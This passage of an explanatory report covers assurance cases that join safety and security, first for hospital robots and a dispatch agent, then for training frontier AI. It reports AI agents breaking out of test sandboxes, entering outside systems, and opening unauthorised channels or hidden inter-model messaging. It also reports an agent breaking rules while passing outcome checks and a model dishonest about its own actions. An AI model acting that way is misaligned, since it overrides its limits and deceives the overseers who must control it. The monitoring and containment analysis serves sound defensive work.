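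The engineers ask how much a piece of evidence should raise their confidence in a claim, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. Suppose a year without security alarms is 95% likely if nobody has broken in and 80% likely if a careful intruder has. A year without alarms is then only weak evidence that there was no intruder.

The method favours arguments from design over arguments from low probability. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. Showing that the core does not contain enough fissile material is more convincing than calculating that an explosive arrangement is unlikely. The same reasoning favours the isolated scanner.

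This rigour takes time, and Bloomfield and Rushby contrast it with a lighter method for everyday devices such as home fridges. The manufacturer could use Assurance 2.0 for the risk of collisions and a simpler method for the risk of late linen deliveries. The hospital won't want to read the full case, so Assurance 2.0 also provides for a "sentencing statement", a short account of why the system is safe, how confident the evaluators are, and the conditions in which people should use it.

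### Templates published in 2026

Engineers can also start from a template. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Australia's national science agency, classifies the claims, arguments and evidence found in AI safety cases. It offers templates for assembling these parts and four patterns for recurring problems. The patterns cover capabilities that developers discover only by testing, systems with no agreed right answers, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a threshold. The paper illustrates the approach with an AI system that evaluates government tenders.

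The pattern for changing systems corresponds to claim 4 in the robots' case. The pattern for systems with no agreed right answers might suit the dispatch agent, because nobody can say which delivery order is correct on a busy morning. The hospital could instead compare the agent's choices with an experienced dispatcher's. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons give weaker support than deduction, especially when nobody has certified the system used for comparison. A comparison on ordinary mornings would also reveal little about forged delivery notes, which might fool the agent but not the dispatcher.

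*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides a template with a narrower purpose, for vehicles that combine camera images with instructions in ordinary language, such as "reverse" or "overtake". It has two patterns, one for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. To fill them in, the engineers list what could happen after dangerous and safe instructions in nine driving situations, including intersections and lane changes.

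The pair is useful because a vehicle that refused every instruction would still satisfy the rejection pattern. The dispatch agent needs the same two claims, that it rejects a forged request for controlled drugs and that it accepts a genuine one, even at three in the morning.

The researchers' case for SimLingo, a driving system that runs in a simulator, includes a background condition near the top that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Someone who wants to cause a crash does not behave randomly, so engineers who reused this condition in a joint case would exclude attackers before the argument began. The manufacturer should check any template for conditions like this.

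### What 3,000 clean trials can support

Suppose the engineers test the detector on 3,000 people and it never misses. If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. The general formula for the highest plausible rate after *n* clean trials is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

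If the system misses once, the test no longer supports the claim. A plan that allows one miss needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim, and the engineers have to choose the plan before they start. If they keep adding trials until the figures look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The trials also have to be independent. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives the example of an AI agent that never broke a particular rule in 456 recorded runs, which came from only 114 tasks, each repeated four times. Counting every run would give an upper limit of 0.66% on the rate of violations, but counting tasks gives a more defensible 2.6%. For the robots, 3,000 camera frames of 30 people may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which would rule out only miss rates above 9.5%.

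Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the measured claim from the useful claim. Here, the measured claim is that the detector found all 3,000 people in the test, and the useful claim is that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients in the hospital. The engineers can infer the useful claim from the measured one only if the people and conditions in the test are a fair sample of those in the hospital corridors.

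An attacker can choose inputs that are rare in normal use. Suppose a certain pattern on a shirt hides the wearer from the detector, and 1 person in 100,000 happens to wear it. The test would have a 3% chance of including such a person, but someone who knows about the pattern can wear it every day. The 3,000 trials would still be good evidence about ordinary visitors but no evidence about that attacker. Likewise, results from a set of attacks cannot be used as a failure rate for normal use. Huang keeps the two kinds of evidence separate.

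Separate trials of the detector and the scanner, even with no failures, do not show that the two fail independently. Suppose the trials show that each fails in at most one in 1,000 dangerous encounters. If the failures are independent, both protections fail together in at most one encounter in a million. If the engineers cannot show independence, they can claim only that both fail in at most one in 1,000, since one fault might cause every failure of both. With 40,000 dangerous encounters a year, the limit is 0.04 harmful contacts a year with independence and 40 without it. Combining the results also lowers confidence. If each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.

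The engineers could test the two protections together instead. The limit of 0.4 contacts a year requires that both fail in fewer than 1 in 100,000 dangerous encounters. To support that directly, the engineers would need about 300,000 joint trials in which the protections never both failed. Most manufacturers would find it easier to use the design to argue that the protections fail independently, then test for common causes of failure such as dust, power loss and tampering.

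These figures apply only to the version tested. Retraining produces a new detector that has not been tested. The engineers can save money by reusing recorded scenes, but if they adjust the detector until it passes on those scenes, the scenes are no longer a fair sample. They should keep a separate set of scenes that the training team never sees.

### Evidence from an agent's recorded actions

The dispatch agent is harder to test because it takes many steps, and a good result can hide a bad decision. Huang examined 456 published recordings of an AI agent serving simulated customers of a telephone company. The usual check, which looks at the outcome, failed 231 of them. Huang added a check of whether the agent followed the company's rules, a check of whether the information it had supported its actions, and a monitor for early signs of failure. Together, the four methods flagged 407 recordings.

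In 32 recordings, the agent saw that a customer's contract had ended, so it was not allowed to restore the line. It restored the line in 30 of them, and 22 of those passed the outcome check. In another recording, the agent twice read that a customer had plenty of data left, told the customer so, and then sold a $2 top-up.

Huang had trained the monitor on the results of the outcome check, so it had the same blind spot and found none of the 30 forbidden restorations. Two methods that agree may therefore count as only one piece of evidence.

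Huang's remedy is an "assurance ledger". For each requirement, the assessor records the evidence, the exact system it covers and one of three results: established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. For the hospital's dispatch agent, part of the ledger might look like this:

| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never release controlled drugs without an approval on record | A software gate blocks the command | Established, for the system with the gate |
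| Never release them on a forged approval | None, because the gate reads only the record | Unaddressed |
| Send urgent medicines before linen | 500 recorded runs with two violations | Addressed but not established |
| Ignore instructions hidden in delivery notes | 300 attempted attacks, none successful | Established for those attacks only |

A gate gives stronger evidence than any number of clean runs, provided every relevant command passes through it. In Huang's replay of the recordings, a gate would have blocked all 30 restorations. But a gate can only block actions, so it can't make the agent do something it has forgotten, such as sending insulin. It also relies on accurate records, so an intruder who can forge an approval can get a command through it.

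The 49 recordings that no method flagged may still contain faults. Huang notes that an agent can be misled by facts that are all true but carefully selected, and none of the methods would detect this. The methods were also simplified versions, and the agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the failure counts are a poor guide to current agents. The ledger is still a sensible way to avoid using a result from one system or set of tests to support a claim about another.

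### A procedure for the reviewer

A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*. Reviewers can spend so long finding the argument that they end up commenting mainly on the presentation. The GSN standard recommends four stages, in order of increasing difficulty: understand the argument, check its form, check that it is clear and complete, and then try to defeat it. For a joint case, a reviewer could expand these into eight steps:

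1. Write down the top claim in plain words, including where it applies, for how long, and how much harm it allows.
2. Follow each main claim to its evidence. If the route is unclear, send the case back before going further.
3. Look for circular arguments, claims without support, evidence that supports nothing, and duplicate labels.
4. Check that every piece of evidence identifies the version and conditions tested.
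5. List the assumptions and background conditions, and ask whether an attacker could make each one false.
6. Search for defeaters to each claim, including claims that seem to concern only accidents.
7. Look for one event that would defeat several claims, such as a stolen password or a corrupted update.
8. Accept the case, accept it with conditions, or reject it, and record the remaining risks and who has accepted them.

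It would be wise to reserve at least five of the review's ten days for steps 5 to 7, since people skip those steps when time runs short. The manufacturer's two teams should each provide a reviewer who did not write the case, and an outsider should check the claims about injuries.

For step 6, the reviewer can use the seven categories in the taxonomy by Gohar and colleagues. They suggest phrasing each doubt as an "unless". The examples here are for the robots:

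| Category | The claim holds unless ... |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | the engineers have treated a year without collisions as proof that the scanner works |
| Context | a technician has set the stopping distance for an empty robot |
| Validity of evidence | the test images included too few wheelchair users |
| Requirements | the requirement covers people who are standing but not people who have fallen |
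| Structure | the detector and scanner share a power supply |
| Adversary | an intruder has changed the scanner's settings |
| Uncertainty | a new floor covering reflects the laser in a way that nobody has tested |

Gohar and colleagues searched 20 years of publications, but few organisations publish their assurance cases, so the taxonomy comes from only six safety arguments in ten papers, including the team's own work on drones. They have not yet tested whether reviewers who use it find more faults, and they warn that people who stick to the categories may overlook something new. The category for adversaries has only one subdivision, malicious intent, so the reviewer will also need a fuller list of attacks, such as Cisco's.

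Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in assurance. One way to resist them is to have somebody write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. The manufacturer could give one engineer the full case and two days to write the best argument for keeping the robots out of the hospital. If the main authors cannot answer that argument, they have found a defeater.

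### Language models as reviewers

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether language models can review assurance cases. They gave four models three safety cases and one security case, and asked for reviews against each stage of the GSN procedure. With three styles of prompt and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews.

The usual error rates could not be calculated because there was no agreed list of the faults in each case. Instead, a researcher rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful they were. The best combination of model and prompt, DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example, averaged 1.95, and the worst, GPT-4o with a plain prompt, averaged 3.59.

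The specific mistakes are more informative than the averages. Two of the cases contained duplicate labels and unfinished claims, so the researchers knew about some faults in advance. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicates but did not always find all of them. They also missed some claims that had no supporting evidence. All four models sometimes reported nonexistent problems or referred to nonexistent parts of the argument. In one review, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that two claims with the same label lacked support, although one of them was supported.

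All the models rated the cases as moderately good overall. But their agreement on individual ratings ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. A manufacturer therefore cannot treat agreement between two models' average scores as confirmation. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Newer ones may do better, but someone would have to test them on cases with known faults.

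The manufacturer can run that test by planting 20 faults in a copy of the robots' case. If a model finds 12 of them, its detection rate is 60%, though with so few faults the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The engineers should also count the false alarms, because each one takes up a reviewer's time. The planted faults should include attacks that defeat safety claims, not just duplicate labels, which are easy to find and seldom lead to harm.

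Models that write assurance cases have trouble with the links between claims. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared cases written by GPT-4o with human-written versions. They looked for the nearest equivalent of each human-written claim or piece of evidence and found a match for 75% to 99% of them. The links between the matched items scored only 0.18 to 0.50 on a measure that combines missing and incorrect links, where 1 is perfect.

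The matching figures are probably too high, because the published formula has no minimum similarity for a match and the average similarity of the text was low. GPT-4o also added the links in a separate step, so a model that wrote claims and links together might do better. Even so, a machine-written case for the robots could contain the right braking test linked to the wrong claim, and a reviewer who only checked that the test was present would miss the mistake.

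Ikhwantri and Marijan then trained a different kind of AI model, a graph neural network, to examine the connections. Given one genuine link and one false one, it ranked the genuine link higher about 76% of the time. It was much better at recognising machine-written cases, with a score of 0.94 out of 1, but the dataset had only seven human-written cases in GSN and 217 machine-written ones. Ikhwantri and Marijan present the tool as a way to decide which cases need closer inspection, not as a measure of quality.

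For now, language models are best used as a second check on steps 3 and 4 of the review. The human reviewer should finish those steps first, so that the model's list does not influence what they look for. The manufacturer also needs to withhold the security branch from any outside service it does not trust, since a complete joint case would be a useful guide for an intruder.

### When to reopen the case

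Engineers used to be able to approve a system and freeze it until the next design change. Lee and colleagues explain why this fails for AI. A supplier may update its model without telling the owner, and retraining, new data or access to another tool can each make earlier evidence invalid. Four kinds of event should reopen the robots' case:

| Trigger | Claims to reopen | Tests before the robots return to full speed | Evidence that can usually stand |
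|---|---|---|---|
| Model update, such as a new detector | 1.1, 1.3, 2.3 and 4.1 | A fresh set of 3,000 trials, all known attacks on the detector, joint tests with the scanner, the signature check and a rollback | Braking tests and scanner failure data |
| New attack, such as a way to blind laser scanners | 2.1, and every claim the attack could defeat | The attack itself on a spare robot, variations on it, and the fallback under attack | Accident data, if the robots have not changed |
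| Incident, such as a collision or a break-in | The claim that failed, and all others that share its evidence | A reconstruction of the event, the failed protection and any repair | Evidence unconnected with the cause |
| Changed use, such as a move to the children's ward | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.1 and all of claim 3 | Trials with children, stopping distances with the new loads, attacks possible on the ward and a delivery drill | Checks of the update process |

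Changes that the manufacturer did not make can also count as model updates. Huang's definition of an agent system covers the model, prompt, written procedures, tools, permissions and surroundings, and a change to any of them may change what the agent does. If the hospital lets the dispatch agent call lifts, the hospital should reopen the case even though the model is the same. The manufacturer's contract should require the supplier to keep the same model version. The manufacturer could also run the same 50 delivery notes through the agent every day, repeating each one several times because the answers vary, and treat a marked change in the results as an update.

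Small updates can also add up. Suppose the engineers accept any new detector that misses at most 10% more people than the last one. After 12 monthly updates, the miss rate could have tripled even though every update passed the test. The engineers should compare each version with the fixed limit in claim 1.1.

A new attack can make a claim doubtful before anyone has tested the attack. If it blinds scanners, slowing to walking pace is no longer a safe fallback, so the robots should go to their bays and stay there while porters take over. The assurance lead needs a record of which claims each fallback depends on, because there will be no time to work this out when a new attack appears.

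After an incident, the engineers can check their predictions. If accidents really cause 0.04 harmful contacts a year, the hospital has about a 4% chance of at least one in any year and about a 1 in 1,300 chance of at least two. A single contact would be a good reason to recheck the figures for the detector and scanner, and the assumption that they fail independently. It would not show that the fleet had exceeded its limit, since a fleet averaging exactly the limit of 0.4 a year would have at least one contact in about a third of years. After two contacts in a year, the manufacturer should presume the case is wrong.

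Buying more of the same robot can be a change of use. If the hospital adds another 100, the expected number of accidental contacts rises from 0.04 to 0.06 a year, and one bad update can reach 300 machines. The calculation for the whole fleet is then no longer valid, even if the tests of each robot still hold.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend more automation so that engineers can update assurance cases often. Software can feed new test results into the case and flag claims whose evidence belongs to an old version. It shouldn't mark a claim as established just because a new result has arrived, since somebody still has to judge whether the result supports the claim. When the assurance lead approves a revision, the hospital should receive a new sentencing statement, and the manufacturer should keep the old case where nobody can edit it. If a robot injures someone, investigators will need to see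 what the manufacturer claimed on that day.

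## Joint safety and security cases for training frontier models

A frontier model that can find and exploit software flaws may use that skill on the computers where engineers are testing it. The security analysis should therefore treat the model both as something to protect from theft and as a possible intruder. In the robots' joint case, by contrast, the intruder is always someone other than the robot.

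An AI model acting as an intruder starts inside the security perimeter, with legitimate work to do and often with many copies running at once. Each version is also more capable, so a test environment that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. Mylius's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) of an untrusted agent inside an AI company started from a similar premise.

Choosing a safe response is easier in training than in the hospital, because a developer who stops a training run usually loses only time and money, while a robot that stops may block the doors of an operating theatre. The developer can therefore make stopping the default whenever anyone is in doubt.

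### An isolation claim that failed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks and had set up restrictions to keep them off the internet. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the agents got round those restrictions, set up unauthorised communication channels and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

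Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes how the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and accessed limited private data. OpenAI called it the most severe activity of this kind by its models to date. It blamed insufficient security controls, combined with models that had advanced faster than it expected.

CIOL reports that OpenAI's investigation found the agents had exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure. The claim that agents under evaluation could not reach the internet proved false.

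CIOL adds that the agents were operating under reduced safeguards. Evaluators often have a good reason for this, since they can't measure how well a model can attack if it refuses to. But once they switch off the refusals, the safety argument depends almost entirely on isolation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards in the company's products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the agents were more dangerous in OpenAI's evaluation than they would have been in its products.

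The result of such an evaluation also depends on the boundary. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot mount a serious attack unaided, and offers a low score from a sealed test as evidence. The argument needs a side-claim that the test stayed sealed. If it didn't, outsiders may be harmed, and the score may not measure the model's unaided ability, because agents that reach the internet could look up answers there.

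The side-claim is also most likely to be false when the model is most capable. The evaluation will correctly find a weak model weak because it stays inside, but a strong model may get out, which is the ability the evaluation was meant to measure safely. Testing the seal only with human testers or an older model does not show that it will hold against the model being evaluated.

To test it properly, the engineer needs an attacker about as capable as the new model, which may mean the new model itself. That test could go wrong in the same way. The safest approach is to let the model attack an inner boundary while a simpler outer one, such as a network with no physical connection to anything else, stays closed.

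SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports incidents at Anthropic and Meta similar to OpenAI's, all tied to tests by the security firm Irregular. A news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a misconfiguration by an independent testing company. A developer that hires an outside tester relies on the tester's claim that the test environment is isolated, and should ask for the evidence behind that claim before the first run.

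### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It acted because of the July incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own framework. Astra was not involved in the July incident. OpenAI confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September.

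Much of the August work was conventional security engineering. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted code), removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. It also designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet. In a joint case, this network design counts as a defence against common-cause failure.

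OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had previously concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

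OpenAI's text contains two 30-minute limits, which is partly why press accounts of the rule differ. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are "expected to pause the activity" if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

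Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports both limits correctly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* mentions only the first. SecurityWeek writes that responders are "required" to pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says the process is "immediately halted", which sounds automatic. In OpenAI's August text, people paused the process, and the company expected them to.

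The rule rightly requires a pause when there is doubt, and it brings safety and security engineers into the same decision. But if both time limits run in full, an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and the pause. That might be quick enough for a team investigating a human intruder, but it is a long time to leave AI agents running. If 1,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds, they take 360,000 actions in an hour.

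The isolation failed again a month later, on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration flaw and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports OpenAI's statement that its monitor caught the model contacting an outside chatbot. If so, monitoring worked as a second layer of protection after isolation failed. A joint case should still hold if isolation fails, so its monitoring evidence should not assume that the sandbox is intact.

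### Safety cases before a training run

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

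The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the technical measures. Developers would review training data for tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They would track whether models can tell that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest. To test containment, developers would carry out a safety analysis, then use partly trained versions of the frontier model to attack their own sandboxes. They would also test every service the model could access, and store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

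The operational part gives several senior people a veto. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research leaders would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. This closes one gap in the August rule, though the run could still continue if someone acknowledges the alert and then hesitates. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model, because its influence could remain after they stop it.

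thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post, outlines the remaining practices. They include written dissents that imagine how the run could fail, much like the counter-case in a conventional review. After an incident, developers would look for the root cause, ask why they had not detected it sooner, and publish what they found.

The same post calls the guidelines a good aspirational list, but argues that a developer could follow all of them and still lack an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One objection is easy to act on, which is that an escape attempt should count as an incident even if a control stops it or the model gives up. Developers can learn something about the next version from a failed attempt, just as aviation learns from near misses.

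OpenAI has published some evidence of this kind. It took the hardest tasks from the cyber evaluation used in July and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI does not report the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's zero attempts would support only a claim that its rate is below 3%, which could still mean about 30 attempts among 1,000 agents. The result also does not carry over to settings where the temptation looks different.

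A safety case for one version of a model is also only a starting point for the next. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Later that month, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and tended to press ahead without permission. To OpenAI's credit, the tests caught the problem.

### Who can stop a run

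Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board provides oversight. Once a model reaches the Critical level, the company requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. This rule was needed because an unreleased model may still harm people outside the company, as the July agents did.

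OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, including the EU's code of practice, covers safety and security in separate chapters. The security chapter is about protecting the company's assets, such as model weights (the numbers a model has learned), training data and customer data. In the July incident, however, the model endangered somebody else's data. The framework also has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, although the July incident was clearly both. A joint case could use the written justification the framework calls for, which explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. A sandbox flaw that the model can find should be near the top of that list.

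In November the company put part of the power to stop jobs into software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that authorises research jobs. Every job that involves an agent must have an approved safety case. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room cuts off further output from the model within 35 seconds, and if Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests. By the earlier figures, 1,000 agents would take 3,500 actions in that time, about a hundredth of what they could do in an hour. The 35 seconds start when the stop is ordered, so if detection is slow, the agents would still run for much longer. A program that an agent has already started on another computer might also keep running.

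At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, senior bodies have the main role. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, describes escalation at Anthropic to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. These arrangements suit a decision about next month's release but are too slow for an agent that is already crossing a boundary. A council also needs evidence about both the network and the model to weigh safety against security.

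Developers can also withdraw a promise to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic had pledged to pause in circumstances like those OpenAI faced in August, but withdrew the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals continued. This argument has some force against a long halt in development, but much less against a pause of an hour, or even 11 days, to repair a sandbox. A framework should treat the two separately, so that competitive pressure never influences the engineer on call. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

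### Do frontier safety cases neglect safety engineering?

OpenAI published its guidelines during an existing debate about safety cases for frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. Proponents usually justify these safety cases by pointing to aviation or nuclear power, but the paper argues that this justification fails if they leave out the techniques those industries use.

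Feakins and colleagues mainly object that much of the frontier literature addresses safety too late. It starts with a finished model and argues that the model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are one part of the evidence. The researchers want developers to identify hazards before training, when they can still change the architecture or the training data, and to keep the safety case up to date until they retire the system. Otherwise, they warn, the case becomes "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company had already decided.

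They also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. The events of July show why this gap matters. To fill it, an engineer would have to explain why a test score supports a claim about the world, and mention that the test environment was sealed.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Clymer and colleagues, whom they criticise, chose to focus on deployment and said that others could adapt the framework to training. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues already asked developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, although Feakins and colleagues find little detail there about the earlier stages. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people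 reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. This is a fair answer for claims about what a model will try to do, since nobody can yet inspect a neural network and show that it will never attack a third party. Bloomfield and Rushby reached much the same conclusion about learned components in general.

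That is a poor answer for the claims that failed in July and September. Those claims were about networks, shared services and configurations, which people built and engineers can inspect, attack and repair. Most of what the critics ask for, such as a hazard analysis before training and a named owner for each claim, can be done without a theory of how the model works internally. A developer could now hold the containment half of its case to a standard close to aviation's, and say openly that the other half is weaker.

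The guidelines partly address the critics' concerns, because they apply before a run and require developers to learn from incidents. But they cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting the case into stages, because the risks at each stage affect the others. Their point that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains is weaker. The history is accurate, but the July agents make it hard to defend organising the work that way.

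### Promises and outside checks up to December 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) comes closer to a joint case for the whole life of a model. It divides that life into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review between stages. During research, when the company is least sure of the model's intentions, it relies most on sandboxes and monitoring. The company relies more on alignment as the model gains wider access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out. It also concedes that events in July showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

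Internal use of frontier models needs caution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees trying a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures.

Around 1 December, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture some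 gains in reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Most of this is still the company's word, and CIOL's account of the July incident also rests on OpenAI's own investigation. To verify the company's claims, outsiders would need different kinds of evidence:

| OpenAI's claim | Evidence so far | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training has no live internet access | The company's description and its own attacks on the boundary | An independent attack, using a model of similar ability |
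| Control Room stops output within 35 seconds | A stated maximum; CIOL found no independent results, and no figures on use or false alarms | Unannounced stops at busy times, with the delay measured |
| Every research job with an agent has an approved safety case | The company's statement | A random sample of cases, including some that reviewers rejected |
| Simple incidents become public within 6 or 12 business days | Six further incidents disclosed, according to Asianet Newsable | The internal incident log, to compare with the disclosures |
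| Perplexity tracks the progress of its models | Published figures from internal code, which InfoCom says outsiders cannot verify | The code and test text, or a shared test run by somebody else |

The company deserves some credit for volunteering the six disclosures, since it gains little by doing so. In one, models in separate training samples used an internal software store to leave messages for each other. The boundary between samples is easy to overlook if the safety case mentions only the internet.

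thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could provide some of the missing checks if its inspectors are allowed to attack sandboxes themselves and publish the results. If they can only read the safety cases that developers send them, they will rely on the same kind of isolation claim that OpenAI relied on in July.

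## Evidence on whether joining the three improves trust

A joint review might have caught the weakness that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet in July, but one failure can't show whether joint reviews catch more weaknesses than separate ones. To find out whether joining safety assurance, security engineering and cyber resilience is worthwhile, researchers would have to study whether it reduces losses, helps assessors judge systems correctly, and makes people more willing to rely on those systems.

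A joint assurance case could increase trust without improving trustworthiness, meaning how well the robots deserve to be relied on. This would happen if it reassured the hospital's nurses but fixed none of the robots' flaws.

### Fewer accidents and attacks

The most direct evidence would compare injuries, successful attacks and lost service at companies that joined the three disciplines with those at similar companies that didn't. The nearest research concerns ordinary safety cases, which are only one part of the joint approach. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked at that research and concluded that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three work at the University of York, which did much to develop safety cases, so they had little reason to be biased against them.

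Some of the main work comes from a NASA-funded project. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields. In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), they drew out seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues consider this a valuable start, but point out that it rests entirely on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own experience. An engineer who has spent months on a safety case may well believe that it helped, but cannot see how the same project would have gone without one.

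Security cases have a shorter record. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020) reviewed 51 papers selected from 8,440 search results. Many explained why security cases matter, but they offered little concrete help with building and maintaining one, and most of their methods lacked validation. Only 12 of the papers had an author from industry. Six justified using security cases partly because the approach was already proven in safety, a reason that is weaker if the safety evidence is as weak as Habli and colleagues say. Mohamad and colleagues ran their search in January 2019, so they could not include later validation studies. They also excluded papers that were only about safety, so their review also covers only one of the three fields.

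Following a detailed standard is the established alternative to a safety case, but it has not been tested much better. Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether its standards "work", or even what that would mean. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances.

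It is hard to answer that by counting losses, because serious losses are rare. Suppose joint assurance reduced some yearly rate of harm from *a* to *b*. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly

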